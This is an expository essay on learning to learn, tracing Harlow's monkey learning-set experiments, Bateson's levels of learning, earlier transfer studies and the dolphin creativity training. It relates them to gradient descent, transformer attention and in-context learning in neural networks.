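# Learning to learn: Harlow's learning sets, Bateson's levels and meta-learned networks

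## What learning to learn means and how it is measured

Learning to learn means learning new problems of a certain kind faster after solving many others like them. Animals, people and artificial neural networks all show this effect. Psychologists have called it transfer of training, deutero-learning and learning set formation, and machine-learning researchers call their version meta-learning.

Learning to learn can be defined precisely by comparing two learning curves, one from a learner's first problem and one from its later problems. Suppose a monkey sits in front of a thimble and a bottle cap, with a raisin under one of them. It lifts one object and eats the raisin if it finds it. The experimenter then puts a new raisin under the same object as before, shuffles the objects' left and right positions, and lets the monkey choose again. Each choice is a trial, and all the trials with one pair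 of objects make up a problem, or task. Over six trials on its first problem, the monkey's share of correct choices might climb from 50% to 75%. (The percentages here are invented, and a real curve averages over several animals or a block of problems, because one monkey on one trial is either right or wrong.) The experimenter then repeats this with a few hundred new pairs of objects. The curve for the late problems also starts at 50%, but it might reach 85% on the second trial and 95% by the sixth.

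Let p(k, t) be the probability that an animal chooses correctly on trial t of problem k. Ordinary learning is the rise in p over the trials of a single problem, which is the slope of that problem's learning curve. Learning to learn is the change in that slope as k grows. An animal that solved all five hundred problems, each as slowly as the first, would show ordinary learning but no learning to learn.

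Gregory Bateson, an English anthropologist, drew two graphs of learning to learn in 1942 without any data, as Thomas (2017) shows in *"Learning to learn" in the 1940s*, a talk on the idea's history. The first showed three learning curves from an imaginary subject, each steeper than the last. For the second, Bateson plotted the height of each curve after ten trials against the experiment number. This turns a family of learning curves into a single curve of learning to learn, and experimenters have done much the same ever since.

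### Why the second trial matters

Most animal studies read the learning curves at trial 2, for a reason Thomas (2019) gives in the encyclopedia entry *Learning to Learn*. On trial 1 of a new problem, the animal doesn't know which object is rewarded, so it can only guess. By trial 2 it has seen one outcome, and it can choose correctly every time by following the rule "win-stay, lose-shift": keep the object if it was rewarded, otherwise take the other. The trial-2 score, the share of correct choices on the second trial of a new problem, is therefore the earliest measure that can show learning about that problem. Six trials per problem became the common practice.

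Scoring the two trials separately also helps distinguish learning a concept from learning to use feedback. Thomas describes an experiment in which he and a colleague gave three rats sixty problems with scented ping-pong balls, where the odd scent was always correct. A rat that had learned the concept of oddity would have scored above chance on trial 1 of a new problem. The rats stayed at chance on trial 1 but averaged 87% on trial 2 over problems 16 to 30, so they had learned to use feedback from a single trial without learning the concept.

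The harder part of the definition is the phrase "of one kind". Learning theorists count two tasks as alike if mastering one makes the other easier, a test that *The psychology of learning*, a short history of the field, calls the transfer criterion. The test is circular here, because if likeness just means transfer, no learner could ever fail to improve across like problems. Bateson saw the difficulty in his own definition and complained that the phrase "a series of similar experiments" was conspicuously vague. Researchers can avoid the circularity by first defining the kind by the recipe that generates the problems (two new objects, one of which is always rewarded), and then testing whether learners improve on it.

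In machine learning, the inner loop is the fast process by which a system adapts within one task, and the outer loop is the slow process that changes the system across many tasks. For Harlow's monkeys, the inner loop lasted six trials and the outer loop hundreds of problems.

### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and a big language model has billions of them. Its activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input. A new input produces new activations, but the weights change only if someone trains the network further.

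Training usually means gradient descent. A loss function scores how wrong the network's output is, and calculus gives the slope of that loss with respect to each weight. The training program then moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

With a weight of 2, a slope of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1.7. Training repeats this step many times. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward instead of being given correct answers, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The monkey is in this situation, since it gets either a raisin or nothing.

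Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network is trained on a very large body of text, and gradient descent adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). In fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights further by training on a smaller, more specific set of data or with reinforcement learning. The model then goes into use, normally with its weights frozen. The prompt is the text or data the model receives before answering.

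Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network whose central operation is attention. At each position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update position i, it multiplies the query at i, entry by entry, with the key at each available position (in a language model, i and all earlier positions) and adds up the products. It divides each sum by a constant and converts the results into positive weights that add to 1. Position i then receives the weighted average of the values, so positions whose keys fit the query better contribute more.

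Attention lets a model use examples near the beginning of a prompt when it computes its output at the end. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a model will very likely answer "maison" without being told to translate into French. This kind of improvement, from examples in the prompt and with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. If it is learning in the full sense, then pretraining is the outer loop, which changes the weights, and reading a prompt is the inner loop, which changes only the activations. A monkey's brain has no such clear separation between the two loops, or at least none that an experimenter could see from the monkey's choices.

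Deep learning theorists have adopted this view. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) starts from the classical setting, in which a learner faces a distribution of input-output pairs, a loss function and a class of candidate functions. Its chapter on transformers then moves "from learned functions to learned algorithms", and treats in-context learning both as running an algorithm and as Bayesian prediction.

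### Bayes' rule

The Bayesian reading needs one formula. Bayes' rule gives the degree to which evidence should shift belief between two hypotheses, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by the probability of the second, before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

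In the monkey's problem, the hypothesis "same" means that the raisin stays with one object throughout, while "random" means that the experimenter flips a coin before each trial to place it. If the raisin is under the thimble on trial 1, the probability that it is there again on trial 2 is 1 under "same" and 1/2 under "random", so finding it there gives a likelihood ratio of 2. A novice that starts with even odds of 1:1 moves to 2:1. Two more repeats bring the odds to 4:1 and then 8:1, which is a probability of about 89% for "same".

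A veteran that has met nine "same" problems for every "random" one starts at odds of 9:1, or 90%, slightly past the point the novice reached after three repeats. One repeat takes the veteran to 18:1, about 95%. Both learners apply the same rule to the same evidence and differ only in their prior odds, which earlier problems supplied. In this picture, the outer loop sets the prior and the inner loop updates it. Whether any animal or network does something equivalent to this arithmetic is contested.

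### The idea before 1940

Thomas traces the idea of learning to learn, under other names, to the 1890s at the latest. Psychologists often credit its discovery to Harry Harlow of the University of Wisconsin, who published his monkey experiments in 1949, but Thomas points out that neither Harlow nor Bateson claimed the idea as original.

Its ancestor was the doctrine of formal discipline, the belief that hard study in one subject strengthens memory and learning in all the others. Many writers on education held this belief before experimental psychology existed. The American psychologist and philosopher William James doubted it, and in 1890 he reported an experiment on himself. He learned 158 lines of a poem by Victor Hugo at about 50 seconds a line, spent 38 days memorizing the first book of *Paradise Lost*, and then learned another 158 lines of Hugo at about 57 seconds a line. James admitted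 that he was tired the second time, so he persuaded four other people to try something similar. Three got faster after training, one only barely, and James discounted the two larger gains because the test itself had gone on long enough to serve as practice. Thomas describes the experiment as confirming James's skepticism, but this overstates mixed results from five people.

James's explanation has held up better than his data. Actors he questioned told him that years of learning parts had not improved their memories but had taught them to study a part systematically. He concluded that practice improves people's methods of recording facts but not their native power of retention. In a footnote, he also mentioned that two of his students had learned a second series of nonsense syllables much faster than the first, which is close to the modern idea of learning to learn. James attributed this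 to rapid habituation to the material, and the record of the experiment was lost.

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth made a more careful case against formal discipline in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). In one experiment, they had people practice marking every printed word that contained both an e and an s, and tested them before and after on marking other sorts of words. In another, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved, but with one exception they improved less on other shapes than on shapes like those they had trained on. Accuracy could differ even between neighboring sizes: one person's typical error was 6.2 square centimeters on areas of 41 and half that on areas of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where the old task and the new one share identical elements.

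They also noted that all their tests measured how well people performed a second task, and none measured how fast people could then improve at it. Training in one function, they wrote, might fail to raise ability in another but still enable people to improve in it more quickly. Their results are therefore strong evidence against formal discipline, but they leave open whether training in one function speeds up learning in another.

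Researchers had made some measurements of learning to learn by the 1930s. In 1937, Ward had twelve people memorize sixteen lists of nonsense syllables, and they needed fewer trials as they went on. But all twelve learned the lists in the same order, so easier lists toward the end would have produced the same result.

The evidence from animals was mostly anecdotal, and much of it came from Robert Yerkes, the leading American student of apes. He reported in 1929 that over weeks or months of experiments chimpanzees seemed to adapt to problem-solving in general, beyond what each problem taught them. His earlier work shows how unreliable the effect could be. *The Mental Life of Monkeys and Apes*, his 1916 monograph, describes a young orangutan named Julius, who had to choose among boxes, a different few of which were open on each trial. In the first problem, the correct choice was the leftmost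 open box. In the next, it was the second from the right, and Julius spent more than a thousand trials on this without getting a single series of ten all correct. Yerkes then made the first from the right correct, expecting Julius to solve this quickly because it mirrored the first problem. Julius kept choosing the second from the right, scoring 4 out of 20 on the first day and 0 out of 20 on the sixth.

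According to *Comparative cognition in the 1930s* (Dewsbury, 2000), Yerkes took sudden solutions as a sign of ideas, a capacity he thought only apes and humans had. Gradual improvement across hundreds of similar problems would have been irrelevant to what he was looking for, and it can only be seen over a great many problems. Bateson thought in 1942 that controlled experiments on learning to learn would prove almost impossible.

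### Four accounts and five disputes

Harlow held that practice on many problems of one kind builds an ability to solve such problems quickly, which he called a learning set. Bateson held that learning to learn differs in logical type from learning an answer, because it changes the set of alternatives from which the learner chooses. Other psychologists, including Harlow's student Marvin Levine, argued that animals bring hypotheses or expectations to a new problem and learn from experience which ones are useful. Machine-learning researchers have shown that an outer loop of training can produce a second learning algorithm, which then serves as the inner loop.

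These accounts part on five questions:

- Is sudden insight the product of earlier, slower learning?
- Does the speed at which a species or a machine learns to learn say anything about its rank among minds?
- Does a transformer run a learned learning algorithm on its prompt, or does the prompt only pick out a task that the model learned in pretraining?
- If it does run one, to which of Bateson's levels of learning does that belong?
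- Does a system that has acquired its own way of learning also acquire its own objective?

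## Harlow's view: practice on many problems builds the ability to learn

Harry Harlow found learning sets partly because monkeys were expensive. When he joined the University of Wisconsin in 1930 to do animal research, it had no animal laboratory, so he tested primates at the local zoo until he could keep a small colony. Psychologists who worked with rats used untrained animals for each experiment, but Harlow couldn't afford to do this with monkeys, so he gave the same ones problem after problem. Sidowski and Lindsley, in *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, suggest that he might otherwise have missed learning sets.

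Harlow had data showing this effect well before he named it. Thomas points to a paper that Harlow submitted in 1942 and published in 1944. After a preliminary series of discriminations (problems of telling a rewarded object from an unrewarded one), the monkeys solved most new ones in a single trial or less. Harlow introduced the term "learning set" in 1948, in his presidential address to the Midwestern Psychological Association. The *Psychological Review* published the address in 1949 as *The Formation of Learning Sets*. The first graphs of results in the address closely match Bateson's imaginary ones.

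### The 1949 experiment

Harlow tested eight rhesus monkeys in the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, which his laboratory had designed to test every animal under the same conditions. The monkey sat in a cage in front of a tray with two food wells, each covered by an object. Between trials, the experimenter lowered a screen and reset the tray out of the monkey's sight. Thomas thought the main purpose of the apparatus was to keep experimenters from accidentally giving away the answer.

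Each monkey worked through 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects. The first 32 problems lasted 50 trials each, the next 200 lasted 6 trials, and the final 112 averaged 9. Each monkey therefore made about 3,800 choices, more than 40% of them on the first 32 problems. Because every problem had at least six trials, Harlow could compare the first six trials across all the problems.

The monkeys learned slowly at first. In Rowland and McGuire's summary of Harlow's experiments, the animals did no better than chance over the first three trials of a problem and chose correctly only about 75% of the time after six. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that they averaged 52% on trial 2 of the first eight problems. On the last 112 problems they averaged over 90% on trial 2, and almost all the learning took place between the first trial and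 the second. *Structure learning in action*, a later review, gives a final figure above 95%.

Even a skilled monkey can only guess on trial 1, which makes that trial a useful check for other cues. If the monkeys had smelled the food or read the experimenter's movements, they would have beaten chance on trial 1 too. Monkeys do beat chance when the objects themselves provide a clue. Medin describes a 1963 experiment in which Harlow and two colleagues put some of the test objects in the monkeys' home cages beforehand. Those objects were always correct for one group and always wrong for another, and both groups scored above chance on trial 1.

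A trial-2 score above 90% also means that Harlow's monkeys must have been using both halves of "win-stay, lose-shift". About half of a monkey's first guesses succeed. If it always stayed with a rewarded object but guessed at random after a failure, it would be right every time after a success and half the time after a failure, for a score of 75%. To pass 90%, it has to choose correctly more than 80% of the time after each kind of outcome.

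Medin rules out two simpler explanations of the improvement. The monkeys could not have learned one answer that worked for every problem, because a feature that marked the correct object in one might mark the wrong object in the next. They were also not just getting used to the apparatus, because monkeys in experiments of this type get plenty of practice at pushing objects aside for food before the series begins. Harlow's experiment had no group that practiced for as long on only a few objects. Later researchers ran that comparison and found that 2,000 trials on six repeated problems gave monkeys no clear advantage over untrained ones.

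### Reversals, positions and children

In the last 112 problems, after the monkey had learned which object hid the food, Harlow moved the food to the other object and kept it there. The monkey had no warning, so its first choice after the switch was nearly always wrong, and only its next choice could show what it had learned from the failure. The monkeys made many errors on these reversals at first, even though they had already solved 232 ordinary problems. Rowland and McGuire report that the monkeys reached 97% correct with practice.

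Harlow also mixed two types of problem that call for opposite habits. Over about 350 problems, six monkeys with experience of object problems alternated between blocks of those and blocks of position problems, in which the food was always on the same side, whatever object covered it. Their scores on object problems dipped slightly after the first position block and then stayed high, while their scores on position problems rose steadily to 85%. Harlow took this as evidence that learning sets can be fairly separate, so that an animal can build a second one without losing the first.

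The 1949 paper also included children aged two to five, who worked on similar object problems. They improved across problems faster than the monkeys but made the same kinds of mistakes. Sidowski and Lindsley note that a series of similar problems is much closer to how children learn than a single task given to an untrained animal. Harlow treated the human work as unfinished and hoped that "those brave souls who study real men and real women" would extend his limited data.

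### The forgotten variable

Harlow thought his results exposed a general mistake in the psychology of his time. The dominant theorists, above all Clark Hull and his followers, explained behavior as a great many connections between stimuli and responses, which rewards had strengthened one by one. Harlow denied that anyone's intellect or personality was simply the sum of such connections. He granted that Hull's school had always stressed an animal's history, but in their experiments they had mostly built up single habits and measured how far each one spread to similar stimuli. Most researchers gave an animal one task and treated its learning as an isolated episode, although animals outside the laboratory meet many tasks in succession. Harlow called past experience "the forgotten variable in current learning theory and research". In his view, the most important learning for primates is learning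 how to learn efficiently in the situations they often meet.

Harlow thought that a monkey trained on 232 discriminations, and then on 112 more with reversals, had gained "a generalized ability" to learn any new discrimination or reversal with great ease. In his view it had not acquired 344 specific habits, or 456 if each reversal counted separately. He doubted that it would do much better than chance on the first trial if shown an old pair of objects again.

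Harlow claimed that his monkeys forgot the individual problems and acquired a general ability to learn, but they could have acquired that ability and still remembered many of the problems. Later experiments found that monkeys do remember them, often for weeks or months, so he was wrong about forgetting.

The ability is also less general than his phrase suggests. The rule "win-stay, lose-shift" works equally well for ordinary problems and reversals, so if a learning set were only this rule, a monkey trained on one type should do perfectly on the other from the start. Medin found that training on object problems sped up reversal learning in several primate species, but that the transfer was far from complete. This fits with the many errors Harlow's own monkeys made on their first reversals. Harlow had shown that practice builds skill with one type of problem, and that some of that skill carries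 over to a similar type.

### Infant monkeys

If only practice mattered, a young monkey should form learning sets about as well as an older one with the same training. Harlow's laboratory could test this in the 1950s, when it began breeding its own monkeys. Mason, Blazek and Harlow (1956), in *Learning capacities of the infant rhesus monkey*, found that infants could learn single discriminations at 150 days of age and had some ability to form learning sets during their first year.

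In *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960) compared groups aged 60 to 360 days. The ability to learn a first discrimination improved with age until about 150 days and then leveled off. Learning set formation was below the adult level in every group, and the youngest infants showed almost none. Sidowski and Lindsley estimated that learning sets develop at roughly 12 to 18 months of age.

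A five-month-old monkey could learn one problem about as well as a one-year-old, but even the one-year-old gained less than an adult from solving a long series. In terms of the learning curves p(k, t), the rise over the trials of a single problem matures months before the change in that rise from one problem to the next. Practice may still build the ability to learn, but only in an animal old enough to benefit from it.

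The laboratory at first separated infants from their mothers and raised them in individual cages, and many of them developed severe behavioral problems. Their upbringing, as well as their age, may explain part of the gap between infants and adults, though it would be odd for a poor upbringing to hold back learning sets while the ability to learn single discriminations developed on schedule.

### Error-factor theory

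None of this explains what changes in the monkey. Harlow based his answer on the monkeys' mistakes. In 1950, he reported that the errors monkeys made while forming a learning set followed a few patterns, each of which would be sensible in some other situation. He called these patterns error factors, and Medin lists the four main ones.

Stimulus perseveration is the repeated choice of the wrong object. The monkey keeps choosing it without reward because of an innate or learned preference for that object or aversion to the other. Harlow measured this by counting runs of consecutive errors, which became rarer with training.

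Differential cue errors arise because each reward is ambiguous. Suppose the food is under the thimble, and the thimble is on the left for the first two trials. A monkey that finds the food can't tell whether it was rewarded for choosing the thimble or the left side, and either choice will keep working until the thimble moves to the right. Harlow compared errors on the trial when the correct object first changed sides with errors on comparable trials when it had not yet moved. With invented numbers, 30 errors in 100 trials of the first kind and 15 in 100 of the second would give a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that moving the object did not increase errors.

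Position preference, the habit of reaching to the same side whatever is there, accounts for only a small share of monkeys' errors. In response shift, a monkey that has already found food under the right object switches to the wrong one. Harlow attributed this to a tendency to explore the object the monkey had left alone. Response shift is usually measured as the number of errors after a rewarded choice minus the number after an unrewarded one.

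In 1959, Harlow turned this list into a theory. He assumed that the correct response is available to the monkey from the beginning but has to compete with these wrong tendencies. In his theory, learning consists of a single process, inhibition, which weakens unrewarded tendencies, and a monkey has formed a learning set when it has eliminated them. Practice therefore adds no new responses, so an experienced monkey does better than a novice only because it has fewer wrong tendencies.

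The theory neatly explains why practice on some objects helps with others. A habit of reaching to the left is the same on problem 1 and problem 300, so a monkey that loses it early is free of it on all the later problems. The urge to try the other object works the same way. Stimulus perseveration is harder to explain this way, because a monkey that has stopped favoring the thimble has no obvious reason to stop favoring the next object it likes. For the lesson to carry over, inhibition would have to act on preferences in general.

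### What Medin found wanting

Medin complained in 1972 that Harlow had never set out the specific assumptions of error-factor theory, so it was hard to say which results would count against it. For example, another psychologist had proposed that monkeys gradually stop carrying anything over from one problem to the next. The proposal seemed to fit Harlow's theory, but Medin could not tell whether the evidence that had since accumulated against the proposal also counted against the theory.

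His other complaint was that the errors don't disappear. Harlow had reported that the ratio for differential cue errors fell toward 1 with training. Davis, McDowell and Thorson found in 1953 that the number of these errors fell, but the ratio, if anything, rose. Preferences for particular objects also persisted. In an unpublished 1966 study, experienced monkeys did well a day later on problems where their first choice had been correct, and their performance dropped only on those where it had been wrong. They had probably gone back to the objects they originally preferred.

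Response shift raises a similar difficulty. Early in training, monkeys choose better after a rewarded first choice than after an unrewarded one, but late in training they choose better after an unrewarded one. By the usual measure, response shift becomes more visible with practice. A defender of Harlow could reply that strong preferences hide it at first. A novice whose first choice fails has probably picked an object it likes and will keep picking it, which adds to the errors after unrewarded choices. As the preferences weaken, the urge to explore becomes visible. This may be right, but checking it requires knowing how strongly each error factor acts at each stage, and Medin pointed out that nobody could work out what proportion of choices a given factor controlled.

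The error patterns are also weak evidence for inhibition in particular. Medin built a computer model on a different principle, in which monkeys learn what reward to expect, and it produced much the same pattern of errors as real monkeys.

Two of Harlow's own results are also hard to explain by inhibition alone. If inhibition were the only process behind both single discriminations and learning sets, the two abilities should mature at about the same age, but in infant monkeys they don't. The experiment with alternating blocks is even harder to explain. The monkeys had to ignore position in one block and rely on it in the next, yet they kept their skill at object problems while their scores on position problems went on rising. A monkey that had lost the tendency to choose by side would have had to relearn it in every position block. Inhibition could still account for the result if the monkeys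 suppressed the tendency only during object problems, but then they must also have learned to tell which type of problem they were facing.

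## Bateson's view: kinds of learning differ in logical type

In 1942, six years before Harlow's address, Bateson centered his account on the ability to recognize types of problem. In his view, an animal that has faced many similar problems has learned what kind of situation it is in, and this differs in kind from learning an answer.

### The 1942 paper

Bateson came to the subject from anthropology. His paper, "Social Planning and the Concept of Deutero-Learning", was a comment on one by Margaret Mead, his wife and fellow anthropologist. She wanted social scientists to stop steering people toward a planned society and to look for value in each act instead. Bateson asked how people acquire such an abstract habit of mind. According to Visser (2003), in *Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind*, the psychologist Lawrence Frank had told Bateson that laboratory animals become "test-wise"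 after several experiments and learn new tasks faster than untrained animals do.

Bateson called this effect deutero-learning and learning within one experiment proto-learning. He drew his two graphs to separate them, but noted in a footnote that no real curve shows proto-learning alone, because some deutero-learning must also occur during a single experiment and steepen its curve.

His main claim was about what the test-wise animal has acquired. He thought it was a habit of "punctuating" the stream of events, which means dividing it into short sequences of a familiar pattern. He took four such patterns from the psychology of his day:

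- In a Pavlovian experiment, meat powder follows a buzzer after a fixed interval, whatever the dog does.
- In instrumental reward, food comes only if the animal performs some act, such as lifting a leg.
- In instrumental avoidance, a shock follows a warning unless the animal acts in time.
- In rote learning, each response is the cue for the next one, as when someone recites a list.

An animal that had known only Pavlovian experiments would expect to be able to predict events from signs but not to influence them. Bateson thought that people acquire fatalism, passivity and a belief in free will in the same general way, though often from other people rather than from repeated trials. He also sorted cultures by these patterns. He wrote that the Trobriand Islanders see events partly as Pavlov's dogs do, while the Balinese combine rote learning with avoidance. His evidence for the Trobrianders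 was one scholar's reading of another's field reports. Visser remarks that Bateson generally used data to illustrate his concepts, not to prove them, and the cultural comparisons are best read as illustrations.

### Russell's theory of types

Bateson still had no theory of how learning an answer relates to learning a habit of punctuation. He found one through Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. They met at a conference in 1946, and Wiener, a former student of Bertrand Russell, introduced him to the theory of logical types that Russell had developed with Alfred North Whitehead.

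Russell devised the theory of logical types to avoid a paradox. If the class of all classes that are not members of themselves is a member of itself, then by definition it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Russell ranked individual things lowest, classes of things next, and classes of classes above those. A class can only have members of lower rank, so it makes no sense to ask whether it belongs to itself.

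Bateson explained this with chairs. The class of chairs is not a chair. Tables and lampshades are "nonchairs", but the class of chairs is not a nonchair either, because it is of a higher logical type than the objects in both groups. He compared confusing the types to eating the menu card instead of the dinner.

He then applied the distinction to rats. A rat that gets a shock when it investigates a strange object will learn to avoid that object. But Bateson argued that it will not learn to stop exploring, because the purpose of exploring is to find out which objects are dangerous, and the rat has just done that. He concluded that exploration is a class of acts, and that reward and punishment need not affect the class as they affect single acts.

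### Errors and the player who never learns

Bateson set out his levels of learning in "The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication". Tosey (2006), in *Bateson's Levels Of Learning*, dates the essay to 1964 and Bateson's addition on Learning III to 1971. Bateson sorted kinds of learning by the kinds of error they correct, and he began with a figure who makes no such errors.

The "player" in the mathematician John von Neumann's game theory performs every calculation that a game calls for and always acts on the result. In matching pennies, where one person wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the player works out that any pattern would give its choices away, so it chooses at random. The player also calculates the value of information and makes an exploratory move to get it if it is worth having.

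The player can still lose, since the move most likely to succeed sometimes fails. But it learns nothing from losing, because it had already used all the available information correctly. When the same problem comes up again, it will repeat the calculation and make the same choice. Bateson classed all of this, however complex, as Learning 0.

Real animals ignore or misuse some of their information, so they can learn from their errors. Bateson pointed out that a situation may contain information about both the set of alternatives and which member of that set is right. Someone translating a French letter might pick the wrong meaning of a word from a French dictionary, which is an error within the right set, or might take the letter for Italian and so use the wrong set. When the right and wrong sets overlap, a learner can also be right for the wrong reason. For example, a monkey that chooses by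 position may reach left, happen to find the raisin under the thimble there, and so be rewarded for using the wrong set.

| Level | What changes | Animal case | Human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning 0 | Nothing: the response is fixed | A trained monkey picks the same correct object every time | A worker hears the factory whistle and knows that it is noon |
| Learning I | The choice within a set of alternatives | A dog comes to salivate at a buzzer | A student memorizes a list of nonsense syllables |
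| Learning II | The set of alternatives, or the way the learner divides up experience | A monkey needs fewer trials for each new problem | A person who has rarely been able to influence events becomes a fatalist |
| Learning III | The system of such sets | None: Bateson thought other mammals probably incapable of it | A religious convert's whole character reorganizes |
| Learning IV | Learning III itself | None in any single animal | None in any single person |

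Bateson kept Learning IV mainly for completeness. He suggested that evolution and individual development together achieve it, since evolution has produced a species whose members can sometimes reach Learning III.

### Repeatable contexts

Learning I is a change in response to the same situation. A dog that did not salivate at a buzzer on Monday does so on Friday. But Friday's buzzer comes after fifty earlier ones, each followed by meat. If the dog's history counts as part of the situation, the dog hasn't changed. It was always an animal that would ignore a first buzzer and salivate at a fifty-first. By that reasoning, everything psychologists call learning would be Learning 0.

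Bateson avoided this by assuming that a context can repeat. By context he meant all the events that indicate to an organism which set of alternatives it must choose from. He hypothesized that animals themselves, and not just the people describing them, divide experience into episodes and treat some of these as the same. He thought that anyone who accepts this must also accept a hierarchy of stimulus, context of stimulus, context of context, and so on. But that does not follow, because a dog could treat Monday's buzzer and Friday's as the same just because they sound alike, which requires no hierarchy.

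The same problem affects the von Neumann player. Its next move may depend on what its exploratory move revealed, so its behavior does change with experience. It remains at Learning 0 only because Bateson counted what it found out as part of the problem rather than as something learned. An ideal reasoner that applied Bayes' rule from the start, with suitable prior odds for every kind of problem it might meet, would also stay at Learning 0, even though its trial-2 scores might climb as a monkey's do. So the level depends partly on where an observer draws the line between a learner's situation and its past.

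Bateson had better evidence that animals recognize kinds of situations. He called a signal that identifies the kind of situation a "context marker". A dog, for example, takes its leash as a sign that it is going for a walk. The audience at *Hamlet* doesn't call the police when a character talks of suicide, because the playbills, the seats and the curtain mark the event as a play.

The clearest animal example is what psychologists called experimental neurosis. An experimenter trains an animal to tell an ellipse from a circle, then makes the shapes more and more alike until the animal can't tell them apart and becomes severely disturbed. An untrained animal given equally unpredictable signals doesn't become disturbed, and neither does a trained one away from the familiar signs of the laboratory. Bateson thought the harness and the smell of the laboratory still marked the situation as one for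 telling shapes apart, when the animal could only guess. The trained animals' other experiences, which the untrained ones lacked, can't explain why the disturbance depends on the surroundings.

### Habits that confirm themselves

In the 1964 essay, Bateson defined Learning II more broadly than learning to learn. An animal shows Learning II whenever experience with one pattern of events leads it to treat a later situation as having the same pattern. It learns the new task faster if the pattern is the same and more slowly if it is not. For example, an animal with long Pavlovian experience might never start the trial and error that an instrumental task requires.

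Bateson called what a learner acquires this way "self-validating" and almost impossible to eradicate, for two reasons. First, a way of dividing up events is neither true nor false, like seeing a bat in an inkblot. Someone who believes that effort brings rewards will, if none come, try something else rather than give up the belief. Second, learners help create the situations they are in. A patient who expects the therapist to behave like a stern father will act in ways that push the therapist into that role. Bateson inferred that such habits, when formed in early childhood, tend to last for life.

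His first reason contradicts his definition. He had just written that Learning II helps an animal only if its expectation is right, and an expectation that can be right can also be wrong. A monkey that expects the raisin to stay under the same object will find its expectation wrong if the experimenter places the raisin at random.

Bateson makes a better argument in his remarks on occasional reward. Animals rewarded only now and then for correct responses learn more slowly than animals rewarded every time, but they persist for much longer after the rewards end. He said that the occasionally rewarded animals had learned not to treat a missing reward as a sign of error.

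Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect can be. If an animal has always been rewarded for a response, one failure is enough to rule out that nothing has changed. If it has been rewarded on only one try in ten, a failure has a probability of 0.9 when nothing has changed and 1 when the rewards have ended, so each failure multiplies the odds that they have ended by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Ten failures in a row multiply them by less than 3. Evidence can still change the animal's belief that rewards continue, but it builds up slowly. Bateson's claim should therefore be one of degree. Some products of Learning II are nearly immune to experience, while others, such as a monkey's skill at a type of problem, keep improving with feedback.

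### Replacing a premise is not Learning III

Bateson's account of Learning III starts from reversal experiments. An animal can learn that X is correct, and later that Y is correct, without getting better at reversals. In that case, one product of Learning I has replaced another. The animal has reached Learning II only if it learns later reversals faster.

Bateson applied the same test to Learning III. A fatalist who comes to believe through psychotherapy that effort makes a difference has exchanged one premise for another. Bateson thought this a considerable achievement for any therapist, but he did not count it as Learning III. For that, the patient would have to become better at changing such premises, or at least less bound by them.

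He gave several reasons why this is rare. The premises tend to confirm themselves. They also save effort, since people who act from character don't have to think through the ethics of every situation. And Bateson thought that a person's self is largely made up of these habits, so questioning all of them at once means questioning the self. He thought people are driven to it by a contradiction between premises that they can't evade, and he warned that the attempt can end in psychosis.

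Bateson did not support this part with experiments. He also noticed that his list of what might count as Learning III includes both acquiring Learning II habits more readily and limiting them. He called this a paradox and did not resolve it.

### The creative porpoises

Bateson moved to Hawaii in the fall of 1964 to work at an institute attached to Sea Life Park, an oceanarium. He soon cited two of the park's dolphins, which he and the trainers called porpoises, as an example of deutero-learning. He had written most of the essay before he reached Hawaii, although Visser presents the dolphins as partly the basis for his levels of learning.

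*The Creative Dolphin Climbs the Semiotic Scaffolding* (Guddemi, 2023) retells the story from a memoir by the head trainer, Karen Pryor. She wanted to show audiences the first step in training, in which a trainer waits for the animal to do something, blows a whistle and throws it a fish. At the first show, a trained dolphin named Malia got no cue, slapped her tail in annoyance and received a fish. She slapped her tail for the rest of the show. At the next show, tail slaps earned nothing, but she got a fish when she threw herself sideways out of the water. This went on for fourteen shows in three days, and the trainers were running out of actions to reward. In the fifteenth show, Malia swam up to speed, rolled onto her back and coasted about fifteen feet with her tail in the air. More new tricks followed over the next few weeks.

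Bateson urged Pryor to repeat the procedure with another dolphin and keep proper records. Pryor and two graduate students, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly, did so with Hou, a young female rough-toothed dolphin, and published the results in 1969. Three observers, one watching through the tank's glass wall, transcribed each session in 15-second intervals. Pryor gives her own later account in Pryor and Chase (2014), *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*.

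Hou learned slowly. She usually began a session with whatever had earned fish in the last one, and when that failed she fell into a routine of leaping and circling, once 25 times in a row over twelve and a half minutes. In session 15 she tried three old behaviors without success, then slapped her tail while circling and got a fish, and went on to do it 17 times. In session 16, after a ten-minute break, she performed eight different behaviors. Four were new, including a midair spin that she did 44 times. She kept producing new behaviors until the training ended after 32 or 33 sessions, by which time they were too complex for the trainers to tell apart and describe.

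Bateson's version differs from the record. He placed the breakthrough in the fifteenth session, probably because Malia's show was the fifteenth. He also wrote that nobody had ever observed Hou's four new behaviors in her species, but Pryor and Chase say that Hou stayed within the species' normal range and that Malia went beyond it.

Hou's trainers also could not keep to the plan of rewarding only something new in each session. To keep her working, they sometimes rewarded old behaviors, coaxed her step by step into particular movements, or gave her fish for nothing. Bateson complained about this, but he also thought the free fish preserved Hou's relationship with her trainer. She was in what he called a double bind, a relationship that she couldn't leave and in which acting on what she had learned put her in the wrong.

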